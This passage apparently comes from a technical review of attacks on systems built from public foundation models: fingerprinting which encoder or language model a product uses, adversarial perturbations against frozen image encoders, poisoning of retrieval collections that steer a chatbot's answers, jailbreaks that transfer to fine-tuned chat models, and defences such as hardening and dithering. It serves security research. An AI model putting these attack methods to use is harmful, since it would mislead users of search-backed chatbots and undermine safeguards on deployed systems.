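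Targets with more classes are easier to identify, because two unrelated images are less likely to get the same label by chance. Chen and colleagues made image pairs for the encoder VGG19 and sent them to classifiers built on VGG16, a closely related encoder. Between 66 and 86 per cent of pairs got the same label if the classifier only distinguished dogs from cats, but at most 13 per cent did if it had 100 classes. Accuracy also depends on the starting images, and was only 65 per cent with random noise in place of photographs, even with 100 pairs per candidate.

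These encoders are old, but the idea also works on CLIP. In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which of six candidate encoders, including CLIP, each of 18 image classifiers used. They assumed that the attacker could query the candidates but did not have their weights, so they estimated gradients from about a million queries per candidate, at a cost of roughly $100. The attack needed only about 310 queries to the target. It identified the encoder in 16 of the 18 classifiers and gave no answer for the other two.

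Some of those successes rest on little evidence. The method picks a candidate whose score stands out from the others, however low that score is. For a CLIP-based classifier of 101 kinds of food, only one of the 50 images made for CLIP matched, and the method picked CLIP because none of the images made for the other encoders matched. Of the 16, one more depended on two matches and another on three.

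Fu and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, a language model that answers questions about images. They correctly picked its image encoder, the CLIP encoder for 336-pixel images, from seven versions of CLIP and its open reproduction OpenCLIP. Identifying such a system's language model does not identify its image encoder. According to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), text-based methods can mistake two systems for the same model when they share a language model but have different image encoders.

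### Fingerprinting text encoders and language models

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer. A text encoder turns the question and the documents into features, and the system passes the closest matches to a language model. In *The TellTail of Embeddings*, Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tried to identify the encoder in such systems. They used 53 encoders. The attacker had 19 of them as candidates and had to answer "unknown" for the other 34.

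When the system displayed its search results in order, the attacker needed 20 ordinary questions to identify the encoder correctly in every case. In a harder test, the attacker saw only the chatbot's answer. For each candidate encoder, Garra and colleagues wrote questions about an unrelated subject, such as George Washington, and added 30 tokens of text optimised to move each question's features towards those of passages about Harry Potter. They chose the text to work on that candidate but not on the others. If the chatbot said its documents were about Harry Potter, it probably used that encoder. With ten such questions per candidate, or 190 in total, they correctly identified 49 of the 53 encoders (92.5 per cent).

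The next test used OpenWebUI, a popular chatbot application that can rewrite a question before searching. Accuracy fell to 83 per cent, mainly because the rewriting damaged the added text. Always answering "unknown" would already have scored 64 per cent. The attack missed three of the 19 candidates and wrongly matched six encoders that were not on the list, including `nomic-v1`, which it mistook for its successor, `nomic-v1.5`.

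An attacker can identify a language model with much simpler questions. Parikh asked 94 models to name things such as a bird, a smell or a villain in one word, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, the method multiplies the probabilities that a candidate would give the observed answers, and picks the candidate with the highest product. This is Bayes' rule with every candidate equally likely at the start. The method identified the exact model 28 per cent of the time from five answers, 55 per cent from ten and 92.5 per cent from forty.

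Knowing how popular each model is could help an attacker identify the target's model more accurately. In a blind test on ten models from a second provider, with each of the twenty best questions asked twice, Parikh's method made two mistakes. In one, the true model came a close second. The method would have chosen correctly if the attacker had assumed from the start that the true model was at least 35 per cent more common than the one ranked first.

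Identification is less accurate when an application adds its own instructions. Parikh asked each model twenty questions twice and identified 90 per cent of models without any instructions, but 74 per cent when the model had first been told that it was "Ava, a friendly assistant". *Invisible Traces* (2025), which studied language models inside applications, reports 70.8 per cent accuracy from one output and 79.4 per cent from ten. LLMmap, an earlier method that relies on specially written prompts, reached 74.4 per cent in the same study, compared with over 95 per cent in its developers' own tests on a different set of models.

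Fingerprints may also connect a product to a model its seller has not named. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) compared 165 models by their answers to requests such as naming a random number. Palmyra X5 was about as close to one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 as two samples from the same model usually are to each other. Parikh found the same pairing. This similarity gives an attacker a good reason to download that version of Qwen3, although it does not prove that Writer started from it. If the fingerprint matches a closed model such as Claude, the attacker has no weights to download.

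### What defeats identification

Fingerprinting works best when the target's model is on the attacker's list of candidates. When Chen and colleagues tested 18 classifiers built on an encoder that was not on their list, the method wrongly named a candidate for five of them. Fu and colleagues removed the correct encoder from the list in six cases and got one wrong answer. Parikh's method always names the closest candidate, even when the target's model is not on the list.

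How often a false match misleads an attacker depends on how concentrated the market is. Suppose an attacker's method always identifies an encoder that is on its list of candidates, and wrongly matches an unlisted one at Chen and colleagues' rate of 5 in 18. About 96 per cent of its identifications will be correct if the list covers 86 per cent of possible targets, compared with about 61 per cent if it covers 30 per cent. Concentration therefore improves an attacker's chances even when the attacker tests the target instead of guessing.

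Heavy fine-tuning can hide a model's origin. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy in identifying the encoder generally fell as developers retrained more of it, especially for encoders with batch normalisation, a step that rescales features using statistics that change during training. Bruckner reports that one language model, a version of Nemotron that NVIDIA built from Llama 3.3, gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama.

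Limits on queries also help the defender. Chen and colleagues' method would take 2,000 queries to test 20 candidates with 50 pairs each, compared with 700 for seven candidates. An attacker with a smaller allowance could test the most popular candidates first. When Garra and colleagues could see the search results, they didn't need more queries for more candidates, because they used the same 20 questions for all of them.

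A correct identification can also become outdated. Providers can replace a model without changing the name they sell it under, and services such as OpenRouter may send successive requests to different providers. In Parikh's check, four of ten ordinary requests for Llama 4 Maverick went to the provider that was serving Gemma 4. A model's settings can also lead to a wrong identification. When Kimi K2.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, the method attributed its answers to the older Kimi K2. An attacker who prepares offline therefore has to check again before using the result, and even then the next request may reach a different model.

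## Attacking a correctly guessed model that is used unchanged

An attacker gains most from a correct guess when the developer has left the downloaded encoder frozen. Such a system computes $h(f(x))$, where $x$ is the image, $f$ the encoder and $h$ the head. The attacker has an exact copy of $f$, so they can compute exact gradients of the features $f(x)$ without the head, the labels or the training data. The head gets information about the image only through these features, so an attacker who can distort them can usually distort the answer too.

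### Driving an image away from its own features

Inkawhich and colleagues call the simpler of their two attacks Away From Start. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, within the budget $\mathcal{S}$, that makes the features of the altered image as unlike the original's as possible:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of features. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The attacker uses PGD to alter the image so that the similarity between its features and the original's falls from 1.

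The attack is meant to defeat an out-of-distribution detector, a check that rejects inputs unlike anything the task covers. Inkawhich and colleagues expect most systems built on encoders such as CLIP to need one. A classifier of aeroplanes, trains, dogs and cats must otherwise give one of those four answers even to a photograph of a bicycle. For zero-shot systems they used a detector called Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which gives each image the score

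$$S(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the description of class $i$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the score responds to differences between classes. The score is high when the image matches one class much better than the rest. The system accepts images that score above a threshold, which Inkawhich and colleagues set so that 95 per cent of ordinary valid images pass.

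Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.20 to each of the other three classes. With $\tau$ at 0.1, its score is 0.48, and a system with a threshold of 0.40 accepts it. If an attacker lowers the "dog" similarity to 0.21 and the others stay the same, the score falls to 0.27, just above the minimum of 0.25 for four classes. The system then rejects a good photograph, and its operator may never notice.

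Inkawhich and colleagues tested the attack on CLIP models from Hugging Face trained by OpenAI and LAION. They used four tasks: OxfordPets (37 breeds of cat and dog), Food101 (101 dishes), and sets of 20 and 100 classes from the image collection ImageNet. They altered every valid test image using 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the results when the attacker guesses the model correctly, for the largest LAION vision transformer in the test and for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which was then the most downloaded model for zero-shot image classification.

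| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rejected after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OxfordPets | LAION ViT-H/14 | 92.0% | 0.2% | 98.7% |
| OxfordPets | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 93.0% | 7.0% | 93.5% |
| Food101 | LAION ViT-H/14 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 98.9% |
| Food101 | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 91.3% | 0.2% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet-20 | LAION ViT-H/14 | 92.3% | 2.7% | 99.3% |
| ImageNet-20 | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 91.4% | 8.2% | 97.2% |
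| ImageNet-100 | LAION ViT-H/14 | 91.2% | 1.3% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 87.1% | 3.3% | 62.7% |

The 0.2 per cent accuracy on OxfordPets is well below the 2.7 per cent expected from random guessing. The attacker never gave the program the correct breed, but moving the features away from their starting point was enough to move them away from the right answer.

The detector's results varied more. Two smaller OpenAI models rejected only about half of the altered ImageNet-100 images, but their accuracy was at most 0.5 per cent, so they mislabelled nearly all the images they accepted.

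Random noise of the same strength did very little harm. Inkawhich and colleagues also tried smaller budgets on OxfordPets, and 8/255 still did severe harm. In their plots of image features on ImageNet-20, most altered images were still mixed in with ordinary valid images at 4/255, but at 8/255 they formed a separate cluster that was hard to distinguish from unfamiliar images.

The altered features were interpreted using a tool that finds a text description to match an image's features. The tool described an altered photograph of a salamander as a painting of a cat. More often, the description kept the subject but added something about the texture, or became vaguer, such as "sandwich" for a hamburger.

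### Making noise pass for a chosen class

The second attack does the reverse. It starts with an image of random noise, which the detector ought to reject, and alters it until the system accepts it as a particular class. Because CLIP's image and text features share a space, the attacker can use a written description as the destination. Let $g(x)$ be the image's features in that space and $t(y)$ those of the sentence "this is a photo of a" followed by the class name $y$. The attacker solves

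$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \cos\big(g(x+\delta),\, t(y)\big) - \lambda \cos\big(g(x+\delta),\, g(x)\big)$$

The first term pulls the features towards the class name, and the second pushes them away from the original noise, as in Away From Start. The second term's weight, $\lambda$, was 0.25 in the experiments. The attack would work without this term, but Inkawhich and colleagues had found that it helps the result carry over to other models. The attacker needs the name of one class, but no example images or list of the other classes.

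They made 1,000 such images for each of two tasks, OxfordPets and ImageNet-20, using 500 steps. The target was LAION's ViT-H/14, and they computed the attack on it and a smaller LAION model together. The target assigned every image to the chosen class, and the detector accepted every one.

A stricter threshold would not have helped. A randomly chosen altered noise image scores higher than a randomly chosen real pet photograph 99.8 per cent of the time, so any threshold that rejected the noise would also reject nearly all the photographs. A person would not be fooled, because the altered images contain some structure but look nothing like photographs. The attack therefore suits systems that process images without anyone looking at them.

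### Tasks other than classification

The same encoder can support many kinds of system, and an attack on its features can harm all of them. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, used nearly the same formula as Away From Start, but first subtracted the average features $\mu$ of a set of images:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\big)$$

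Some encoders give all images rather similar features, so without this correction even unrelated images can have a high cosine similarity. The correction slightly improved the attack on each of the four encoders tested.

Their alterations were fainter than those of Inkawhich and colleagues. They changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 and aimed for a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 2.5 steps. Moving every value by the full 16 steps would give 24 decibels.

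| Task | Encoder | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Classification | DINOv2 ViT-S | Accuracy | 96.3% | 0.1% |
| Zero-shot classification | CLIP | Accuracy | 56.0% | 0.03% |
| Segmentation | DINOv2 ViT-S | Overlap with correct regions | 81.4% | 11.6% |
| Finding images of the same building | DINOv2 ViT-S | Mean average precision | 82.1% | 0.6% |
| Captioning | SigLIP | CIDEr score | 131.4 | 16.4 |
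| Yes/no questions | SigLIP | Accuracy | 95.9% | 76.0% |
| Questions with other answers | SigLIP | Accuracy | 76.9% | 41.6% |

Segmentation means labelling each pixel with the object it belongs to, and CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions. The building search is the easiest of three versions that Pulfer and colleagues tested. A much larger DINOv2 model was slightly more robust on this version, but its precision still fell from 85.2 to 7.4 per cent.

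To measure how much an attacker loses by not knowing the head, they also computed attacks on the complete systems. An attack designed for the DINOv2 segmentation system lowered its score to 9.2 per cent, only slightly below the 11.6 per cent that the attack on features achieved while ignoring the head. But the images altered by the segmentation attack left classification accuracy at 40.6 per cent, far higher than the attack on features did.

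The last three rows concern PaliGemma, a Google model that combines the image encoder SigLIP with a much larger language model, Gemma. Pulfer and colleagues attacked SigLIP alone, which takes much less computation because Gemma does not have to be run. After the attack, PaliGemma described a picture of three dogs sniffing around a fire hydrant as a cat eating a dead mouse.

Other researchers have varied what they attack inside the encoder. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that attacking both the features and the attention mechanism, which a transformer uses to weigh the parts of an image against one another, significantly harmed performance on several tasks. The method can also be applied to sound. *SoundBreak* (2026) includes an attack that minimises the cosine similarity between the features of an original recording and those of an altered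 version.

### When changing the features is not enough

A large change in the features does not always change the answer, because the head may depend on a few directions in the feature space while the attack moves the features mostly in others. This is most likely in tasks that rely on subtle differences, such as telling real photographs from AI-generated ones.

Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked detectors of AI-generated images that consisted of a frozen encoder and a small trained head. The budget was 8/255. They counted an attack as successful if the detector had classified the original image correctly and got the altered one wrong:

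| What the attacker used | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The encoder's features alone | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| The encoder and a substitute head | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| The complete detector | 100% | 100% | 62% |

The attack on features alone worked on about half of the images for CLIP and Swin, another vision transformer. Because there are only two possible answers, scattering the images at random on either side of the boundary would succeed about as often.

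The attacker can close most of the gap by training a substitute head. Musso and colleagues trained one to place the features of real and generated images near those of the sentences "this image is real" and "this image is fake". They then used PGD to alter each image so that its features moved away from the matching sentence and towards the other. The attack on the CLIP detector succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time, whether its head had one, two or three layers. With only 100 real and 100 generated images for training, the attack succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time. Success fell to 70 per cent when the attacker trained on different data from the developer's and did not know how the developer had varied the training images.

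In this case the attacker must know the task and collect some examples of it, but these requirements are modest. The DINOv2 detector was harder to fool, even for an attacker with full knowledge of it. Musso and colleagues attribute this to the stability of DINOv2's features. However, their attacks used at most 14 steps. Pulfer and colleagues used 50 and reduced DINOv2's classification accuracy almost to zero, so relying on DINOv2 for protection would be unwise.

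An attacker can also avoid the problem by copying another image's features. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), the attacker chooses a target image $x_t$ and looks for a small change that satisfies

$$\lVert f(x_t) - f(x+\delta) \rVert_2 \le \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a small number. If the features are close enough, almost any head will give the altered image the same answer as the target image. Chen and colleagues used the same principle to fingerprint encoders, but they could change their images as much as they liked. Here the altered image must still look like the original, which makes a close match harder to achieve.

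### Limits of the image experiments

In all these experiments the researchers passed digital files to the model, without printing or photographing the altered images or sending them through a service that might crop or compress them. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that resizing or flipping an image can undo their attack, which limits its use in practice because many services resize every upload. An attacker who knows how a service resizes images can include that step when computing the gradients. Inkawhich and colleagues resized images at random during their attack to help it work on other models, but they don't report whether it still works after a real service processes the images.

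Their budget of 16/255 is also fairly large. The strong results at 8/255 from all three groups show that the attacks do not need a budget that large, although a smaller one leaves less room for error if the target differs from the public model.

The detectors in the 2023 experiments were a weak test of the attack, because MCM and the similar method that Inkawhich and colleagues used with trained heads are meant to recognise unfamiliar photographs, not to withstand an attacker. A detector designed for that purpose might do better. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) observes that altered images gather in a particular region of CLIP's feature space, and proposes a detector that compares each image with a few captions chosen to represent that region. The observation fits the separate cluster that Inkawhich and colleagues saw. But the detector relies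 on CLIP, which is public too, and an attacker who knew the captions could try to keep the altered image away from them.

### Text encoders used for search

Developers also tend to use text encoders unchanged. If a search system ranks passages by how close their features are to the query's, an attacker who can add text to the collection, for example by editing a public wiki, can write a passage that ranks highly for queries on a chosen subject. This exploits the encoder in the same way as evasion, though it is not strictly evasion because the attacker adds a document instead of altering the user's query.

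Text is harder to optimise than an image because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. The attacker uses the gradients to find promising substitutions, then tests them on the downloaded model. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) applied this kind of method to nine popular encoders. Each passage began with a message the attacker chose, followed by text optimised so that the targeted queries would retrieve the passage.

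An attacker who knew the exact query could get a passage ranked first every time on all nine encoders. Targeting a subject without knowing how users would phrase their questions was harder. Still, adding ten passages to a collection of 8.8 million put at least one in the top ten results for more than half of such queries on six of the nine encoders. Targeting queries on any subject was harder still, and adding 100 passages put at least one in the top ten for between 5 and 20 per cent of queries on most encoders.

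One of the nine was the MiniLM encoder that led Friedman's July 2026 download ranking. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that by February 2025 it had over 300 million downloads and appeared in more than 70,000 code projects on GitHub. It was also the default encoder in OpenWebUI, the chatbot application that Garra and colleagues later used to test fingerprinting. An attacker targeting OpenWebUI could therefore guess the encoder without sending a query.

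Ben-Tov and Sharif tested OpenWebUI with its default settings. They gave it the seven Harry Potter books to search, added ten hostile passages prepared earlier for a different collection, and asked 20 questions about Harry Potter. The application retrieved at least one hostile passage for 65 per cent of the questions, and 35 per cent of its answers portrayed the character negatively. When they added the hostile message without the optimised text, the figures were 5 per cent and zero. The test was small and covered only one subject, but it used real software and the attack worked without adjustment.

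Some encoders resist attack much better than others. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) attacked eight encoders with full knowledge of their weights, adding 50 passages to each of three large collections. They measured how often at least one of these passages reached the top 20 results for new queries. The rate was between 89 and 99.5 per cent for Contriever, an older encoder, and between 0.3 and 11 per cent for Qwen3's encoder. For GTE, it was zero on all three collections.

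These figures may be low partly because Li and colleagues targeted queries on all subjects and used an older optimisation method. Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted one subject at a time with a stronger method, and found that a Qwen3 encoder was about as vulnerable as their original nine encoders were on average.

Even meaningless text can outrank a real answer. Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, changed strings of punctuation and letters one character at a time, keeping each change that raised the string's similarity to a given query. The strings could not contain words from the query. In 32 of 35 combinations of encoder and collection, they scored higher on average than the best relevant passages. The method needs only the encoder's scores, not its gradients, but it tried 50,000 changes per query, which an attacker with a downloaded copy can do offline.

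Such strings are easy to spot, and filters for unnatural text also caught the passages that Ben-Tov and Sharif first produced. But when they also optimised for fluency, the new passages got past the filter and kept most of their effect. ColBERTv2, which compares queries and passages word by word, resisted Gupta's strings better than the other encoders, and relevant passages outscored the strings on five of the seven collections.

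A correct guess seems to matter even more for text than for images. Li and colleagues tried the passages they had made for each encoder on the other seven, and the success rate was below 1 per cent in every case.

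## What fine-tuning, alteration and secrecy protect against

The attacks on frozen encoders depend on the attacker and the target having the same weights. Developers can defend against them by fine-tuning the downloaded model, altering each input before it reaches the model, or keeping the model's name secret. Many developers fine-tune to improve accuracy and might hope that it also improves security, but the evidence that it does is weak.

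### One perturbation for many fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning changes some layers of an encoder much more than others. Ban and Dong, in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), compared the weights of three image encoders before and after fine-tuning. They found that the layers closest to the input, which pick out edges and textures useful for almost any task, changed least. An attack on those layers therefore has a good chance of still working after fine-tuning.

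Ban and Dong looked for a single pattern $\delta$ that an attacker could add to any image in order to fool any model fine-tuned from the encoder. The attacker needs the public encoder and a collection of general photographs, but not the target's task, data or new weights, and can prepare the pattern before the target exists. The best version of the attack solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_x \lVert f^k(x+\delta)\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_n \lVert f^k(n+\delta)\rVert_F^2$$

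Here $f^k$ is the output of layer $k$, normally the first, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of its squared values. The first term averages over ImageNet photographs $x$. It makes the layer's outputs as large as the budget allows, and the distortion then passes through every later layer, regardless of how fine-tuning has changed them.

The second term averages over images of random noise $n$, whose mean and spread vary from image to image. Photographs for a new task may be much darker or have more contrast than ImageNet's, and the noise keeps the pattern from relying on ImageNet's range of colours. Ban and Dong call this uniform Gaussian sampling.

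They allowed a change of about 13 steps out of 255 and measured the error rate on ten classification tasks after fine-tuning. The table gives the averages.

| Encoder | Best earlier method | Ban and Dong's attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-101 | 59.3% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-16) | 77.7% | 95.3% |

The noise term contributed about 5 points of the result for ResNet-101 and about 1 point for the vision transformer, so most of the result came from lifting the first layer. Attacking the middle layers was more effective on ImageNet itself. The first layer was the better target only after fine-tuning had changed the other layers.

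These error rates include mistakes that the models would have made anyway. Ban and Dong also tested each pattern at four stages of its preparation and reported the best result, but a real attacker with no access to the target could not tell which stage worked best. The error rates also varied widely around their averages. On two of the ten tasks, the models built on ResNet-101 made errors on less than 15 per cent of the altered images. The transformer's error rate, however, was at least 84 per cent on every task, and transformers are the more common choice for recent image encoders.

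### Training the head or the whole model

A developer can train only a new head or train the encoder as well. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using 352 image classifiers built on 21 public encoders. For each encoder, they used four datasets, added one or three new layers, and trained either the head alone or all the weights. That makes 16 classifiers per encoder, or 336 in all. The other 16 probably come from a second set they trained on one encoder for a separate experiment.

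Each classifier was the target in turn, and the others built on the same encoder acted as surrogates. That makes 5,040 pairs, so the reported total of about 20,000 comparisons presumably counts several attacks on each pair. The attacker had always guessed the encoder correctly, but knew more about the training that followed in some comparisons than in others.

Attackers benefited most from knowing whether the developer had trained only the head or all the weights. The dataset was the next most useful detail, and the number of new layers hardly mattered. Attacks from surrogate models were nearly as successful as white-box attacks when only the head was new, but much weaker when the developer had trained all the weights. In that case, knowing the other details made almost no difference.

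Arakelyan and colleagues also tried a backbone attack, which uses the public encoder directly instead of a fine-tuned surrogate. It is essentially the Away From Start attack that Inkawhich and colleagues used on CLIP, and it turns an image's features away from their starting point. The attack begins by adding random noise to the image, within the budget. Without the noise it could not start, because similarity to the starting features is at its maximum at the original image, so the gradient there is zero.

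According to Arakelyan and colleagues, the backbone attack did better than almost all the surrogates and was effective "regardless of the target model tuning mode". A plausible reason is that when two developers fine-tune the same encoder, their models both move away from the public weights, often in different directions, so each model may resemble the public encoder more than it resembles the other.

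Their published numbers do not establish whether the attack survives full fine-tuning, however, because their table of transfer rates combines the two kinds of target, which they separate only in charts. On the dataset of pet breeds, for example, the average rates for all 21 encoders lie between 44 and 50 per cent. An attack could reach such an average by fooling nearly every target with only a new head and almost none of the fully trained ones, or by fooling about half of each. Ban and Dong's results are better evidence that an attack can survive full fine-tuning.

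Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack easily beat a strong black-box method, but this result is also less impressive than it sounds, because they allowed that method only ten queries per image. They write that such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

Another experiment compared the backbone attack with attacks that used surrogate models trained with the target's recipe, except for the batch size. The backbone attack did at least as well on average. Both attackers had the same public encoder, so the result suggests that a developer gains little by hiding the recipe from someone who already knows the encoder.

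Some fine-tuning methods fall between these extremes. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that updating intermediate layers, such as attention layers, balances accuracy and robustness better than updating the whole model or only its outer parts.

### Inherited weaknesses in text models

Qin and colleagues looked for the same effect among text classifiers that people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They attacked 20 models using six methods, including misspelling words, substituting synonyms and rephrasing sentences. The attacks succeeded 52.7 per cent of the time on average, and at least 30 per cent of the time against every model.

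Their sample included ten pairs, each made up of a model and a fine-tuned version of it. The fine-tuned model was easier to attack in the eight pairs based on BERT and harder to attack in the two based on ELECTRA, another text encoder. The paper gives the average increase for BERT as 16.84 percentage points in one place and 12.60 in another. The lower figure may be the average for all ten pairs. The paper also gives two figures, 71.3 and 78.57 per cent, for the share of successful attacks on the original model that also succeeded on the fine-tuned one.

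The study suggests that ordinary fine-tuning gives little protection, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes BERT models much weaker. All the test texts came from four collections of reviews, mostly of films. The two largest increases, both above 30 points, were in pairs where the fine-tuned model was meant for a quite different task: one detects harassment in Spanish tweets, and the other sorts financial text by environmental, social and governance topics. It is unclear what the correct output of such a model would be for a film review. About half of all attacks succeeded, so many would have worked on both models in a pair even if the fine-tuned model had inherited no weaknesses.

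Language models inherit weaknesses too. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce material it has been trained to refuse. They fine-tuned each of eight public chat models in five ways, for tasks such as following instructions, programming and solving math problems. The attacker prepared prompts on the public model without access to the fine-tuned one.

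Prompts from a standard method worked on the fine-tuned models 9 to 40 per cent of the time, depending on the public model. A method that first learns from other fine-tuned copies which prompts are likely to carry over succeeded 63 to 89 per cent of the time. Prompts worked best on models derived from the one the attacker had used to prepare them. Tan and colleagues also adapted Ban and Dong's attack on early layers to text, but it succeeded only 2 to 11 per cent of the time, so that approach seems much less useful against language models.

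The experiment favoured the attacker in one respect, because the same researchers made both the targets and the attacker's practice copies, using well-known public datasets. A company's private training could change a model more, particularly if it included examples of harmful requests and refusals. But Promptfoo's *Pretrained Leak Jailbreak*, an entry summarising the paper in a database of language-model vulnerabilities, reports that the attack still succeeded more than 42 per cent of the time with 2,000 such examples.

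### Hardening a downloaded encoder

A developer can also fine-tune specifically for security. In adversarial fine-tuning, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the correct answer anyway. This often makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares several defences against AdvEncoder, an attack that requires the public encoder but no knowledge of the task. The comparison used a small image encoder and a task with ten kinds of object. PGD-AT, MART and TRADES are general methods of adversarial training, while Gen-AF is for pretrained encoders. ZePAD is the paper's own defence.

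| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 66.1% | 46.2% |
| PGD-AT | 22.2% | 19.0% |
| MART | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| TRADES | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Gen-AF | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| ZePAD | 82.1% | 73.3% |

The three general methods all reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and two of them left the model performing worse under attack than it did with no defence. Gen-AF's effect on ordinary accuracy is harder to judge. Lei and colleagues write that it lowered accuracy by 13 points, from 81.99 to 68.69 per cent, but in their own experiments the undefended encoder scored only 66.14 per cent on this task. The higher starting figure must come from a different baseline, perhaps a model with all its weights fine-tuned. How much accuracy a developer would lose by using Gen-AF therefore depends on what they would otherwise have used.

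ZePAD combines three encoders, each with its own head. Two are public encoders of different kinds, which the developer hardens by adversarial fine-tuning. This fine-tuning penalises wrong answers on attacked images and keeps the distances between those images' features similar to the distances between the original images' features. The developer trains the third encoder on local data, using only ordinary images.

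The system gives more weight to whichever encoder's classifier is more confident. If $m_i$ is the highest probability that classifier $i$ assigns to any class, its weight is

$$W_i = \frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3}, \qquad c_i = m_i\, e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

If an attacked image leaves the two hardened classifiers 90 and 70 per cent confident in their answers and the ordinary one 50 per cent confident, their weights are 63, 27 and 10 per cent. The ordinary classifier, which the attack has confused, therefore has little influence. On an unaltered image, the ordinary classifier is usually the most confident.

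In their strongest test, Lei and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew both public encoders. The table shows the average accuracy over ten pairs of encoders, with a budget of 10/255.

| Task | Ordinary images, no defence | Ordinary images, ZePAD | Attacked images, no defence | Attacked images, ZePAD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 94.8% | 92.9% | 14.2% | 80.1% |
| Objects (STL-10) | 85.7% | 85.1% | 39.1% | 75.6% |
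| Animals | 91.8% | 96.8% | 41.5% | 86.8% |
| Traffic signs | 84.1% | 94.8% | 13.7% | 80.7% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 68.4% | 67.9% | 24.6% | 52.4% |
| House numbers | 73.5% | 94.5% | 14.4% | 89.1% |

The title's "zero-sacrifice" claim is nearly accurate, with a loss of at most 2 points. The large gains on ordinary images come mainly from the third encoder, which learns from the task's own data, and have little to do with security. In a separate test on the animal images, the two hardened encoders alone scored 84.5 per cent, slightly below the undefended encoder's 85.0. Adding the third raised the score to 91.7 per cent.

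That test also separated the effect of hardening from that of using several different encoders. Accuracy under attack was 35.5 per cent for the single undefended encoder, 59.4 per cent for three encoders without hardening and 74.7 per cent for the full system. Using different encoders accounted for more than half of the improvement.

Lei and colleagues call their strongest test white-box, but the attacker had only the public versions of the two encoders, not the hardened weights or the locally trained encoder. An attacker who knew how ZePAD works could pose a much harder test by hardening copies of the same public encoders, training a third on similar data and attacking all three together. A larger budget also weakens the defence. In tests where the attacker knew one of the public encoders, average accuracy under attack fell from 79.5 per cent at 10/255 to 57.8 per cent at 16/255, the budget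 that Inkawhich and colleagues used.

Developers who harden an encoder have reason to be cautious about publishing it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 image models, found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models transfer better to other models. A hardened encoder can therefore protect its owner but, once public, also give attackers a better surrogate for attacking other people's systems.

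### Altering the input

Hardening requires training, which may be too expensive or may damage a model that has to work with other components. A developer can instead leave the weights unchanged and process each image before it reaches the encoder. Pulfer and colleagues observed that resizing or flipping an image can undo their attack.

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, tested Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which printers have long used to imitate many shades with few inks. It goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels it has not yet reached.

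With three levels, the possible values are 0, about 128 and 255. A value of 100 becomes 128, which is 28 too high, so the program subtracts a total of 28 from the neighbouring pixels. If an attacker had raised the original value to 103, it would still become 128, but the neighbours would lose only 25. The attacker's change therefore spreads to other pixels, where it may affect the rounding, and this breaks up the pattern that the attacker designed. Belousov and colleagues then blur the image slightly to smooth out the dots.

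They tested the defence on DINOv2 with two main kinds of attack, ordinary PGD and SIA, which is meant to work even after the image is processed. At each step, SIA makes several copies of the image, randomly resizes, rotates or otherwise alters blocks of each copy, and averages the resulting gradients. The last column of the table shows the worst result when the attacker knew about the dithering and tried to allow for it.

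| Processing | Ordinary images | PGD | SIA | SIA, adapted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | – |
| Horizontal flip | 94.8% | 31.5% | 1.2% | – |
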